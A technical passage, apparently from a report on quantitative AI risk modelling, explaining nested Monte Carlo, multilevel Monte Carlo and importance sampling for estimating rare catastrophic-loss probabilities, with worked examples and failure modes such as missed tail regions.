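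Their experiments include a case much like this one, with an inner standard deviation of 5 and a true probability of 0.1%. With 4 million inner draws, the best equal allocation had a typical error of 50% of the true value. Finding that allocation requires θ, which an analyst normally doesn't know. Setting N to k^(1/3) instead gave an error of about 110%. An adaptive version that estimated the inner standard deviations as it ran and chose M and N itself had an error of 19%.

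Giles and Haji-Ali discuss a rule that takes inner draws for each outer draw until the inner average is a chosen number of standard errors from the threshold, or until a cap is reached. In the test case, with five standard errors and a cap of 10,000 inner draws, an analyst who knew each outer draw's distance from the threshold would need about 500 inner draws per outer draw on average, or 38 million in total instead of 740 million.

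The stopping rule has to be stricter for rarer events. A rule of three standard errors would roughly double the estimated probability here. Nearly all outer draws are below the threshold, and each of them would have a 0.135% chance of being counted as an exceedance. These false exceedances would add about 0.00135 to the estimate, as much as the true probability.

Stopping early can also miss real exceedances. Broadie and colleagues' proof assumes normally distributed inner draws, but draws of a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't are far from normal. In the running example, q = 0.2 gives an expected loss of $2 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold, but the first two simulated years contain no catastrophe 64% of the time. When that happens, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the error margin is infinite, so the algorithm never simulates that value of q again. Broadie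 and colleagues partly guard against this by blending each estimated standard deviation with the average over all outer draws.

Starting with 50 years would be safer, since the chance of seeing no catastrophe at q = 0.2 falls to about 1 in 70,000. The analyst can check for both kinds of error by raising the starting number of years and tightening the stopping rule, then seeing whether the estimate changes.

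Adaptive sampling is useful when f is a step function and most outer draws are far from the step. It helps much less when f is smooth, such as a square, because an error in any inner average then affects the result.

### Using a formula for the inner average

An exact formula removes the inner loop and its bias. In the test case, it reduces the work from 740 million draws to 74,000. Reducing the number of outer draws as well requires a method such as importance sampling, which takes more of them from the dangerous region.

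The analyst can also reduce the bias by using a formula for part of the inner average. Suppose a risk model simulates the number of successful attacks and then the damage from each. If the two are independent, the analyst can multiply the simulated number of attacks by the average damage per attack instead of simulating each attack's damage. This leaves the inner average unchanged but reduces the variance of each inner draw, and the bias is proportional to that variance. If the standard deviation in the test case fell from 10 to 5, 2,500 inner draws would give the same bias as 10,000 draws at the original standard deviation.

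Gordy and Juneja think banks make a mistake when they simplify a risk model until it has a formula. The error from a wrong formula doesn't shrink with more computing, and it may bias the value of every position in a portfolio in the same direction. They prefer to run the best available model with a few noisy inner draws. Their argument is strongest for large portfolios, where independent errors in many positions cancel. If a single catastrophe dominates the loss, few errors cancel, and N has to be large. In either case, an analyst can test a simplified formula by running long inner simulations of the full risk model for a few outer draws near the threshold.

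### Fitting a curve to the inner average

If there is no formula for the inner average, the analyst can use a surrogate, a fitted function that predicts that average from Y. The analyst simulates a modest number of outcomes, fits the function to them by regression, and uses its predictions in the outer loop. Outcomes simulated at one value of Y then help to estimate the average at others.

In the test case, the analyst could draw a million values of Y with one outcome each and fit a straight line. The line would have a standard error of about 0.03 at Y = 3, giving a relative error of about 10% in the probability. The total error would be about the same as before, with a million inner draws instead of 740 million.

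This works so well because the true relationship is a straight line. If the inner average were instead Y + 0.1(Y² − 1), the true probability of exceeding 3 would be 0.0065. The best-fitting straight line would not change, so the surrogate would still give 0.00135, about a fifth of the true value. The overall fit would look fine because the omitted quadratic term accounts for only 0.02% of the variance of X. More draws would make the analyst more certain of the line without correcting this error.

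*Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off in choosing a surrogate. With regression on a fixed set of functions, the mean squared error falls almost as fast as 1/k for k inner draws, but generally only to a floor that depends on the functions chosen. Kernel smoothing, which averages nearby outcomes, can avoid the floor, but its error falls more slowly as inputs are added, at a rate of k^(−4/(d+2)) for d inputs when d is above 2. Plain two-loop simulation achieves k^(−2/3) however many inputs there are, so kernel smoothing has the slower rate when there are more than four, as in the ransomware scenario, where the uncertain attack steps alone account for nine.

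A surrogate is therefore useful when inner draws take a lot of computation, the inputs are few and the inner average changes smoothly. Researchers can test surrogates on problems with known answers. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023), for instance, measures errors over 1,000 repetitions against an accurate reference value. An analyst with a new risk model has no such reference, and doubling the number of draws won't reveal a badly chosen curve.

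A better check is to run long inner simulations at outer draws that the surrogate places near the threshold. In the curved example, the line predicts 2.7 at Y = 2.7, while the true inner average is 3.33. With 10,000 inner draws the standard error is 0.1, so the gap would be obvious. The check should also include some draws that the surrogate places well below the threshold, because a bad surrogate may put dangerous inputs there.

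### Reusing inner draws

The plain algorithm uses each inner draw for one value of Y only. Sample recycling uses the same inner draws for many values, with different weights. Suppose the analyst draws N outcomes from a distribution with density h, and the density of X given Y = y is g(x|y). The inner average at y is then approximately

(1/N) × sum of Xⱼ × g(Xⱼ|y) / h(Xⱼ)

An outcome gets a large weight if it is more likely under y than under the distribution that produced it. The analyst must be able to calculate both densities, and h must cover every outcome that matters for any value of Y. Unlike a surrogate, reweighting requires no assumption about the shape of the inner average.

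Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, the mean squared error falls as fast as in a single loop if the number of outer draws grows with the number of inner draws. But they measure the computing budget in inner draws and leave out the work of calculating the weights, which they expect to be small.

In the test case, computing a weight takes about as much work as drawing a normal variable. Keeping the error from recycling to roughly 10% would require about 110,000 shared inner draws, and using them for 74,000 outer draws would take about 8 billion weights. Recycling would therefore be slower than the plain algorithm. Feng and Li (2021), in *Sample Recycling Method*, make the same comparison in general terms and conclude that recycling is worthwhile only when an inner simulation takes much more computation than a weight. A risk model that takes minutes to simulate one attack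 would meet that condition.

Recycling also correlates the errors in the inner averages. An unlucky inner sample, which affects only one outer draw in the plain algorithm, can now push thousands of averages in the same direction, and adding outer draws doesn't cancel the error. Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 years of the running example at q = 0.001 and recycles them for every other q. Those years have a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case every recycled expected loss would be zero, even at q = 0.5, and so would the estimated probability of exceeding $1 billion.

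Feng and Li reduce this problem by dividing the outer draws into blocks and simulating a fresh inner sample for each block, so that no sample is used for values of Y far from its own. The usual standard error treats the outer results as independent, so it leaves out the error they share. The simplest way to see this shared error is to repeat the whole calculation several times with new inner draws and compare the answers. But if the inner samples in every repeat contain too few catastrophes, the answers can all be zero, so the analyst should also count the catastrophes in each sample.

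## Multilevel Monte Carlo for nested quantities

Two-loop simulation is slow because every outer draw gets as many inner draws as are needed to keep the bias small. The test case used 10,000 inner draws for each of 74,000 outer draws. Multilevel Monte Carlo gives the full number of inner draws to only a few outer draws. It gets a rough answer from many quick simulations, then adds a series of corrections, each from fewer but more accurate simulations. Michael Giles introduced the method in 2008 to price financial options.

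A level here is a degree of accuracy, set by the number of inner draws. In splitting, a method for rare events, "level" instead means a stage on the way to the event.

### The telescoping sum

Let g₀ be the result of applying f to an inner average of N₀ draws, g₁ the result with 2N₀ draws, and so on up to g_L. Then

E[g_L] = E[g₀] + E[g₁ − g₀] + … + E[g_L − g_(L−1)]

Everything on the right cancels except E[g_L], so the sum has the same bias as a two-loop simulation that uses the largest number of inner draws throughout. Estimating each term separately reduces computation because neighbouring levels usually give similar results, so their difference varies little and a few outer draws are enough to estimate it.

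This works only if both values in a difference come from the same outer draw. With separate outer draws, their variances would add instead of mostly cancelling. The analyst can also reuse the inner draws. Antithetic coupling splits the N inner draws into two halves, with averages A₁ and A₂, and compares the full average with the two halves:

correction = f((A₁ + A₂)/2) − (f(A₁) + f(A₂))/2

Gordy and Juneja split their inner samples in the same way to measure bias. If f is a straight line, the correction is exactly zero. If f is smooth, the errors in the two halves cancel to first order, leaving only the effect of the curvature.

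When f is the square, the correction simplifies to −(A₁ − A₂)²/4. If a single inner draw has variance σ², each half-average has variance 2σ²/N, so A₁ − A₂ has mean zero and variance 4σ²/N. The correction then has mean −σ²/N and, if the inner draws are normal, variance 2σ⁴/N². Doubling N doubles the computation needed for each correction but divides the correction's variance by four.

### Dividing the work between levels

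Let V_ℓ be the variance of one sample at level ℓ and C_ℓ its cost in inner draws. With M_ℓ outer draws at each level, the variance of the final estimate is the sum of V_ℓ/M_ℓ, and the total cost is the sum of M_ℓC_ℓ. At the cheapest allocation, one more inner draw must reduce the variance by the same amount wherever the analyst spends it, which means that V_ℓ/(M_ℓ²C_ℓ) is equal across levels. For a target standard error s, this gives

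M_ℓ = s⁻² × √(V_ℓ/C_ℓ) × (sum of √(V_k C_k) over all levels k)

total cost = s⁻² × (sum of √(V_k C_k) over all levels k)²

In the test case, σ is 10 and the true average of E[X|Y]² is 1. The example is useful because every variance has a formula, although a single loop with two inner draws per pass would be enough to estimate a square. The allocation below has a standard error of 0.01 and a bias of 0.008.

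| Inner draws N | Variance of one sample | Outer draws |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (starting level) | 3.1 | 43,700 |
| 800 | 0.031 | 3,090 |
| 1,600 | 0.0078 | 1,090 |
| 3,200 | 0.0020 | 390 |
| 6,400 | 0.00049 | 140 |
| 12,800 | 0.00012 | 48 |

The multilevel simulation needs about 24 million inner draws in total. A plain two-loop simulation with the same bias and standard error would need about 20,300 outer draws with 12,800 inner draws each, or 260 million inner draws, which is about 11 times as many. For a standard error of 0.001 and a bias to match, it would need about 78 times as many as the multilevel simulation.

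An analyst normally doesn't know the variances or how many levels are necessary, so the program has to estimate both as it runs. It begins with a few levels and a trial batch of outer draws on each, estimates the variances, and adds outer draws where the formula calls for them. It then checks the bias. If the bias falls by a factor of 2^α from one level to the next, the remaining bias is about

|mean of the last correction| / (2^α − 1)

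For the square, α is 1, so the remaining bias equals the last correction, σ²/N. If this is too large, the program adds another level and repeats the process. The analyst must also decide how much of the permitted squared error to allot to bias. In *Multilevel Monte Carlo Simulations of Composite Structures with Uncertain Manufacturing Defects* (2019), Dodwell, Kynaston and colleagues split it equally between bias and sampling error. In *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026), Xu and Wang allot 16% to bias.

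### Three rates that determine the cost

Suppose that from each level to the next, the bias falls by a factor of 2^α, the variance of the correction falls by a factor of 2^β, and the computing time per sample rises by a factor of 2^γ. The total computing time needed to reach a root-mean-square error of ε then depends on whether the variance falls faster than the time per sample rises.

| Case | Total cost is of order | Where most of the work goes |
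|---|---|---|
| β > γ | ε⁻² | The coarsest levels |
| β = γ | ε⁻² (log ε)² | Equally across levels |
| β < γ | ε^(−2 − (γ−β)/α) | The finest levels |

The theorem also requires α to be at least half the smaller of β and γ. Its three cases follow from the cost formula, in which each level contributes √(V_ℓC_ℓ). If β is larger than γ, these contributions shrink geometrically and their sum stays bounded. If β equals γ, every level contributes the same amount, so the sum grows with the number of levels, which is proportional to log(1/ε), and squaring it gives the squared logarithm. If β is smaller than γ, the contributions grow with each level and the last one dominates the sum.

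For the square, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1, so the computation required is of order ε⁻², the same as for an ordinary single-loop simulation. Plain two-loop simulation requires computation of order ε⁻³.

### Why a threshold is harder

For an exceedance probability, f is a step function, and the corrections behave differently. If both half-averages are on the same side of the threshold, so is the full average, and the correction is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the correction is plus or minus one half. Increasing N makes nonzero corrections less common but not smaller.

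The half-averages usually fall on opposite sides of the threshold only when the true inner average is within a few multiples of σ/√N of it, where σ is the standard deviation of a single inner draw. The share of outer draws that close to the threshold shrinks as 1/√N, and so does the variance of the correction. Giles and Haji-Ali prove this using Chebyshev's inequality. If the true inner average is δσ from the threshold, the simulated average lands on the wrong side with probability at most 1/(δ²N). Averaging this bound over all outer draws gives order N^(−1/2), provided that values of δ near zero aren't unusually common.

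With α = 1, β = ½ and γ = 1, the computation required is of order ε^(−5/2), no better than the single-level adaptive method of Broadie and colleagues. Antithetic coupling reduced the variance of the corrections by a factor of about 3.5 in Giles and Haji-Ali's experiments, but for a step function it doesn't change the rate at which that variance decays across levels.

For a rare event, the coarse levels may not be worth simulating. When each level doubles the number of inner draws, Giles and Haji-Ali calculate that a starting level reduces the total computation only if the next correction has a variance at least 11 times smaller than that of the quantity itself. In the test case, where the probability of exceeding 3 is 0.00135, the correction from 5,000 to 10,000 inner draws has a variance only 7.5 times smaller. Using both levels would take 19% more computation than giving every outer draw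 10,000 inner draws. Levels spaced further apart, at 1,000 and 10,000, would save about 14%. Even for an error of about 1%, using levels at 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 would save only about a fifth.

### Adaptive sampling on every level

Giles and Haji-Ali improve the rate by using more inner draws, on every level, for outer draws whose inner average is near the threshold. At level ℓ, each outer draw receives between N₀ × 2^ℓ and N₀ × 4^ℓ inner draws. With N₀ = 32, the range at level 5 is 1,024 to 32,768. The program starts at the minimum and estimates how far the average is from the threshold, relative to the standard deviation of an inner draw. It keeps doubling the number of inner draws until the average is far enough away or the number reaches the maximum. It then computes the final average from fresh inner draws, so that the same draws don't influence both the decision to stop and the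 result.

Only a fraction of about 2^(−ℓ) of the outer draws are close enough to the threshold to need the maximum number of inner draws. They add about 4^ℓ × 2^(−ℓ) = 2^ℓ to the average work per outer draw, the same order as the minimum. But the variance of the corrections falls as if every outer draw had received the maximum. This raises β from ½ to 1, equal to γ, so the total work falls to order ε⁻² (log ε)².

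The proof assumes that no outer draw produces inner draws with extremely heavy tails relative to their standard deviation. The running example breaks this condition because a loss that is $10 billion with probability q and zero otherwise has a fourth moment, in units of its standard deviation, of about 1/q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. The method may still work, because such small values of q are far below the threshold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

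The better rate may not make much difference at the accuracy an analyst needs. At ε = 0.001, ε^(−5/2) is 32 million and ε⁻² (log ε)² is 48 million, using natural logarithms. Constants aside, the latter is smaller only when ε is below about 0.0002. Measured computing time is therefore a better guide than the theoretical rates to which method needs less computation for a particular problem.

Giles and Haji-Ali tested their method on a simplified portfolio with a 2.5% probability of a large loss. The adaptive version used about ten times the minimum number of inner draws on average, but this average grew and the variance fell at the predicted rates. Without adaptive sampling, the best starting level was level 7, which already uses 4,096 inner draws.

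Haji-Ali, Spence and Teckentrup (2021) repeated this test with a modified algorithm in *Adaptive Multilevel Monte Carlo for Probabilities*. For an error of about 0.3% of the true probability, adaptive sampling reduced the computation needed by a factor of around seven, roughly the same as in the earlier experiments. The saving is useful, but few AI risk models have inputs good enough to justify such a small error.

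The adaptive algorithm keeps its existing inner draws when it adds more. It also applies to other kinds of approximation. For example, a risk model might simulate the spread of malware in hourly steps and use shorter steps only when the damage comes close to the threshold. If the squared error of the approximation falls faster than the computation per sample rises, the adaptive method needs total computation of order ε⁻² to estimate a threshold probability. Without adaptive sampling, the squared error would have to fall more than twice as fast as the computation per sample rises for the same result.

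### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Sometimes the analyst knows the probability and wants the threshold, which is the value at risk of the *expected* loss. Giles and Haji-Ali find it by repeatedly guessing a threshold, estimating the probability of exceeding it, and adjusting the guess up or down. They make the simulation more accurate when the estimated probability is close to the target. The amount of computation in their experiments grew at close to ε⁻² (log ε)², though they don't prove that it always will.

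Expected shortfall, the average in the cases beyond value at risk, turns out to be easier. If η is the tail probability, such as 5%, and Z is the expected loss given the inputs, then expected shortfall is the smallest value over all x of

x + E[max(Z − x, 0)]/η

The minimum is where x equals value at risk. A curve is almost flat near its minimum, so a small error in value at risk changes the estimate of expected shortfall by an amount proportional to the square of that error. The first step can therefore have an error of order √ε and still give an error of order ε in expected shortfall.

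The maximum function in this formula has a kink, rather than the jump that appears in a threshold probability. With antithetic coupling, the correction is again zero unless the half-averages are on opposite sides of x, and then it is only about as large as the noise in the averages, which shrinks as 1/√N. The variance therefore falls as N^(−3/2), faster than the amount of computation rises, and Giles and Haji-Ali prove that the second step requires computation of order ε⁻² even without adaptive sampling.

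An analyst who can use either measure therefore has a computational reason to prefer expected shortfall. But dividing by the tail probability η magnifies any error in the average, so a very small η still requires a large simulation.

### Removing the jump

Preintegration replaces the step function with a smooth one by averaging exactly over one uncertain input. The analyst draws all the other outer inputs, finds the value of the remaining input at which the inner average would cross the threshold, and records the probability that this input is beyond that value. Each outer draw then gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

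This would suit SaferAI's ransomware scenario if simulation replaced the formula for the expected loss per gang. Suppose one draw of the other inputs gives an expected loss of $8 million per gang. The total expected loss then exceeds $1 billion if there are more than 125 gangs, and the analyst can calculate the probability of that from the expert's distribution for the number of gangs. Noise in the simulated loss per gang shifts that threshold slightly instead of switching the result from 0 to 1.

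Xu and Wang prove that, under their conditions, the variance of the corrections falls as 1/N with preintegration, compared with 1/√N without it. The computation required is then of order ε⁻² (log ε)², the same as for adaptive sampling. The bias doesn't change, because preintegration leaves the inner averages as noisy as before. The method mainly requires an input that always pushes the inner average in the same direction, so that there is a single crossing point. If the crossing point has no formula, finding it numerically takes extra computation.

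The tests used portfolios of options on 4, 8 and 16 stocks. Preintegration with antithetic coupling needed about 100 times less computation than standard multilevel simulation, and the variance at the finest level was 10,000 times smaller. The reduction in variance shrank as the number of stocks rose. The test conditions favoured preintegration because the first stock moved independently of the others and its option had an exact pricing formula. The standard method also didn't use adaptive sampling, so the results don't show that preintegration beats the adaptive method by a similar factor.

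For portfolios of 32 and 50 stocks, Xu and Wang also replaced the random inner draws with quasi-random points, which cover the range of possible outcomes more evenly. If the outcome varies smoothly with the underlying random numbers, the error of an inner average falls almost as fast as 1/N, rather than as 1/√N. Combined with preintegration and antithetic coupling, this reduced the variance at the finest level by a factor of a million compared with standard multilevel simulation. But a few unusually large corrections accounted for more of the remaining variance, which made the program less stable. Quasi-random points may also help much less when each simulated attack either succeeds or fails, because the outcome jumps instead of varying smoothly.

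### Unbiased estimates for further layers

Choosing the level at random, with no finest level, can also remove the bias completely. The analyst picks level ℓ with probability w_ℓ, simulates its correction once and divides the result by w_ℓ. The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the expected corrections at all levels, including those too fine to simulate routinely.

The method is practical only if the average computing time and the variance are both finite. For the square, the probabilities can fall by a factor of 2^1.5 from one level to the next while the computing time per sample doubles, so the average computing time stays finite. The variance of a correction falls by a factor of four, fast enough to offset the division by w_ℓ. In general, suitable probabilities exist when β is larger than γ. For a step function, no choice of probabilities keeps both the average computing time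 and the variance finite, even with adaptive sampling, which only makes β equal to γ.

Unbiased estimates are most useful when a risk model has more than two layers. If the innermost layers give an unbiased estimate in finite average computing time, the next layer can use it as an ordinary random draw, and the extra layer no longer multiplies the computing time by 1/ε. Giles and Haji-Ali propose this for portfolios whose asset prices must themselves be simulated step by step. In a risk model, it could apply to attackers who choose targets by running their own simulations, as long as their choice depends smoothly on the results.

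### Rare events and empty levels

Estimating a probability p with relative error r requires an absolute error of ε = rp, so ε must shrink as p does. Formulas that give computing time in terms of ε can therefore make multilevel simulation look better suited to rare events than it is.

The starting level still gives 0 or 1 for each outer draw, with a variance of at least about p, so it needs at least 1/(pr²) outer draws, as many as crude Monte Carlo. Multilevel simulation can remove most of the inner-loop computation, but it doesn't make the rare event more common. Preintegration can reduce the number of outer draws, because each one contributes a small probability instead of almost always contributing zero. Analysts can also combine multilevel simulation with importance sampling. *Multilevel Monte Carlo and Its Applications in Financial Engineering* (Sinha and Chakrabarty, 2022) describes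 versions that choose a separate sampling distribution for each level.

A second problem is that almost all the corrections are zero. A correction is zero unless the two half-averages are on opposite sides of the threshold. In the test case, with 10,000 inner draws, this happens in only about 1 in 1,300 outer draws. With a threshold of 4.75, where the true probability is one in a million, and 24,000 inner draws, it happens in about 1 in 1.8 million.

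This can make the program stop too early. Suppose it makes a trial batch of 1,000 outer draws at the level with 10,000 inner draws. There is a 47% chance that every correction is zero, which makes the estimated variance and bias zero too. The allocation formula then adds no more outer draws, and the program stops and reports that it has reached the required accuracy. Estimating the variance to within about 10% takes around 100 non-zero corrections, which requires around 130,000 outer draws, more than the 74,000 in the entire plain two-loop simulation.

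Dodwell and colleagues use a safeguard from an earlier multilevel study of failure probabilities. They estimate the probability of a positive correction as (x + k)/(M + k), where x is the number of positive corrections in M outer draws and k is a small whole number, and do the same for negative corrections. With k = 1 and no non-zero corrections in 1,000 draws, both estimates are about 0.001. Since each non-zero correction is plus or minus one half, the bias could be as large as 0.001, about three-quarters of the true probability in the test case. A program using this figure would keep sampling. The safeguard overstates the variance when data are scarce, which wastes some computing but is much safer than understating it.

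Haji-Ali and colleagues instead assume that the variance and bias follow the theoretical rates, and estimate only the constants in front of them. The program can then predict the variance at fine levels from coarse ones, where disagreements are more common. This works well if the rates already hold at the coarse levels. In the test case, the bias formula was wrong by more than half at 100 inner draws, so a prediction from such coarse levels could be badly wrong. Preintegration reduces the problem, because most corrections are then small numbers instead of zeros. Xu and Wang show that the variance estimates then don't become less reliable at finer levels if the variance falls no faster than 1/N.

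Dodwell and colleagues' study shows how the benefit of using multiple levels changes with the rarity of the event. They simulated an aircraft wing panel made of eight layers of carbon fibre, with small random errors in the angle of each layer, and estimated the probability that it would buckle below a given load. The levels were increasingly fine simulation meshes, not larger inner samples. They also used selective refinement, which stops refining the mesh for a panel once its estimated buckling load is further from that load than the estimated error.

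Crude Monte Carlo on the finest mesh would have taken 13,341 hours of computing to estimate a failure probability of about 11% with a relative error of 3.6%. Multilevel simulation reduced this by a factor of 12, to 1,097 hours, and adding selective refinement reduced it by another factor of 7, to 147 hours.

They then lowered the load so that only about 1 panel in 150 would fail. Nearly all panels were now so far from failing that a coarse mesh was enough to classify them. The average computing time per sample levelled off, at 0.239 seconds on level 2 and 0.244 seconds on level 5. Since fine samples took hardly longer than coarse ones, replacing them with coarse ones saved little time, and a sum with just two levels was more efficient than one with all of them.

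At a relative error of 0.2%, Dodwell and colleagues estimated that their method was 1,173 times faster than crude Monte Carlo, taking 4.4 hours on 1,024 processors instead of 218 days. Most of the saving came from selective refinement. The method simulated more panels than crude Monte Carlo would have, but used the finest mesh only 8,348 times instead of 144 million.

An analyst can't expect the same saving in a nested simulation. Selective refinement relies on a bound on the error of a coarse result, but Haji-Ali and colleagues point out that an average of random inner draws has no such bound. The adaptive methods therefore need more inner draws to guard against stopping too early.

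## Importance sampling and how it fails

Multilevel simulation reduces the work in the inner loop, but the rare event must still turn up by chance in the outer loop. Importance sampling instead draws samples from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common, and weights each sample to correct for the change. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that this can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

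### The reweighting identity

Let g(x) be the density of the risk model's random inputs, h(x) the density of the proposal, and A the rare event. Write 1_A(x) for a function that is 1 when x is in A and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by h gives

P(A) = ∫ 1_A(x) g(x) dx = ∫ 1_A(x) [g(x)/h(x)] h(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over h, so the analyst estimates it by drawing N samples from h, adding up the weights w(x) = g(x)/h(x) of those that land in A, and dividing by N. Sample recycling uses the same weights.

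The estimate is unbiased if h is positive wherever g is positive inside A. Outside A, h can be zero. If h is zero on part of A, the estimate leaves that part out, however many samples the analyst takes.

With p for P(A), the relative error r satisfies

r² = (E_h[1_A w²]/p² − 1)/N

The best proposal is the original distribution conditioned on the event, h(x) = 1_A(x) g(x)/p. Every sample then has weight p, so the variance is zero and one sample gives p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

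### A normal tail

Suppose catastrophe occurs when a standard normal variable Z exceeds 4, which has probability p = 0.0000317. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million samples to estimate p with a relative error of 10%. If the analyst instead samples from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, about half the samples exceed 4. Each of these samples gets weight exp(8 − 4x), where x is its value, and the rest count as zero. The average squared weight over all samples is e¹⁶ × P(Z > 8), or 5.5p². Subtracting p² gives a variance of 4.5p² per sample, so a relative error of 10% requires 4.5/0.1², or about 450 samples.

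Moving the proposal further out produces more hits but not a better estimate.

| Centre of proposal | Share of samples above 4 | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

About 99% of the probability of exceeding 4 comes from values between 4 and 5. A proposal centred at 8 puts only 1 sample in 760 in that range. A run of 450 samples has a 55% chance of missing the range entirely, and when it does, the estimate averages less than 1% of the true value. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) also states that aggressive shifts of a normal distribution can fail badly in a finite sample even though the variance is finite.

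Theorists judge a proposal by what happens as the event becomes rarer. A method has bounded relative error if the number of samples for a given accuracy stays below a fixed limit however small p is. Logarithmic efficiency, as Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, define it, is a weaker condition:

log E_h[1_A w²] / log p → 2 (or more) as p → 0

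A proposal is logarithmically efficient if the average squared weight shrinks almost as fast as p², its smallest possible value, as the event's probability p falls. The required sample then grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. When p is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a threshold, a normal proposal centred at the threshold is logarithmically efficient. Its relative error isn't bounded, however, because the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the threshold. At a threshold of 6, where p is about one in a billion, 690 samples give the same accuracy as 100 billion with crude Monte Carlo.

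A proposal that works well for one threshold may work badly for another, which matters to an analyst who wants a curve of exceedance probabilities. Using the proposal centred at 4 for a threshold of 6 would take about 6,900 samples. *Uniformly Efficient Importance Sampling for the Tail Distribution of Sums* (Glasserman and Juneja, 2008) treats estimating the probabilities for many thresholds at once as a separate problem.

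### The tail that nobody sampled

Now suppose that catastrophe occurs when Z is above 4 or below −4. The probability doubles to 0.0000633. An analyst who knows only about the upper tail keeps the proposal centred at 4, where the chance that a sample lands below −4 is about 6 in 10¹⁶. A run of 450 samples gives an estimate of about 0.0000317 with a reported relative error of 10%. This is half the true value, which lies about ten standard errors above the estimate. A million samples would reduce the reported error to 0.2%, but the estimate would still be half the true value.

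The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because the proposal is positive everywhere. A sample at −4 would have a weight of 26 billion, and over a long enough run such samples would make up the missing half. They also make the true variance about 70 billion times that of crude Monte Carlo. But no feasible run contains one, so the variance the analyst computes from the sample is tiny.

*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives cases in which a standard choice of proposal produces a larger variance than plain sampling, or even an infinite one. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The same is usually true in risk models of catastrophe, since an attack might succeed through unusual skill or through an unusually weak defence.

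Choi and Glynn show that when the proposal is poor and there are too few samples, either no sample hits the event and the estimate is zero, or the estimate settles near the probability of a smaller event inside the one the analyst wanted. They also show that the number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the relative entropy between the ideal and actual proposals, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

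Missing a region is less serious if the region is unlikely. If catastrophe occurred above 4 or below −5, the proposal centred at 4 would give an estimate only 0.9% too low. Its variance would still be so large that, by that criterion, a 10% relative error would take more than 10¹⁷ samples. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* argues from cases like this that analysts needn't find every region when the search takes a lot of computation, because covering the most likely one can be enough for a good estimate, though it also warns of the risk of underestimation. Analysts can rely on this argument only if they have some reason to think that the undiscovered regions are the unlikely ones.

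### What the weights reveal

Importance sampling can also fail visibly, when a few samples carry nearly all the weight. This is weight degeneracy. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1/(sum of squared normalised weights)

where the normalised weights add up to 1. It equals N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. In *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025), one of 1,000 samples had more than 0.4 of the total weight, so the effective sample size was at most about 6.

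When estimating a rare-event probability, samples outside the event get zero weight, and the estimated relative error is √(1/ESS − 1/N), where ESS is the effective sample size and N is the total number of samples. The 450 samples from the proposal centred at 4 have an effective sample size of about 82, which gives the 10% error. The proposal centred at 8 would have an effective sample size close to 1, a clear sign that its estimate is unreliable.

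The effective sample size can't reveal the missing lower tail. If the analyst used the same 450 samples to estimate the probability that Z is above 4 and the probability that it is outside ±4, the weights and the effective sample size would be the same for both, but the first estimate would be right and the second would be half the true value. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that common alternatives, such as one based only on the largest weight, share this limitation because they too depend only on the weights.

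*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) contains a more extreme test. The target distribution had eight separate clusters in 16 dimensions, and the proposal matched one of them exactly. The proposal missed 87% of the probability, but the effective sample size was still 98% to 99.6% of the actual sample size. Neural networks trained to sample from such a target found two of the eight clusters and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, with an effective sample size of 91% to 97% of the actual size. A proposal that fits part of the target very well gets a higher effective sample size than one that covers all of it roughly.

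### Defensive mixtures and separate searches

One partial remedy is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this limits the weights. If a tenth of the proposal h is the original distribution g, then h(x) is at least g(x)/10 and no weight can exceed 10. Importance sampling then needs at most about ten times as many samples as crude Monte Carlo, however bad the rest of the proposal is. When only the upper tail matters, including the original distribution raises the requirement from 450 samples to about 510.

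When both tails matter, the mixture prevents the extreme variance but probably won't reveal the error. Of 450 samples, 45 come from the original distribution, and the chance that at least one of them lands below −4 is about 0.14%. The analyst would need nearly a million samples for a 95% chance of drawing even one from the lower tail. One such sample in a run of 450 would raise the estimate to about 350 times the true probability. An analyst who sees such a jump should look for another failure region instead of discarding the sample as an outlier.

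Searching for failure regions before choosing the proposal works better. In this example, about 32% of samples from a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4 fall outside ±4, so the search finds both tails at once. The analyst can then use an equal mixture of normals centred at 4 and −4, which again needs only 450 samples.

The wide distribution could also serve as the proposal, and would need about 1,750 samples. But this works only with few inputs. If the risk model had ten more inputs that didn't affect the outcome, and the analyst widened those too, it would need about 71 million samples, 45 times as many as crude Monte Carlo. The analyst could still use the wide distribution to search for both tails quickly.

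An analyst can also start an optimiser from many random points, or ask people who know the system to propose different routes to failure. If separate searches keep finding the same regions, the analyst can be more confident that none is missing, but there may still be a region that is hard for every method to reach. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the event.

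### Choosing a proposal with the cross-entropy method

With many inputs, the analyst can't choose a good centre by inspection. The cross-entropy method picks a proposal from a family h_φ, such as normals with different centres, by minimising the relative entropy between the ideal proposal and h_φ. The unknown p drops out of this calculation, and the task becomes to maximise

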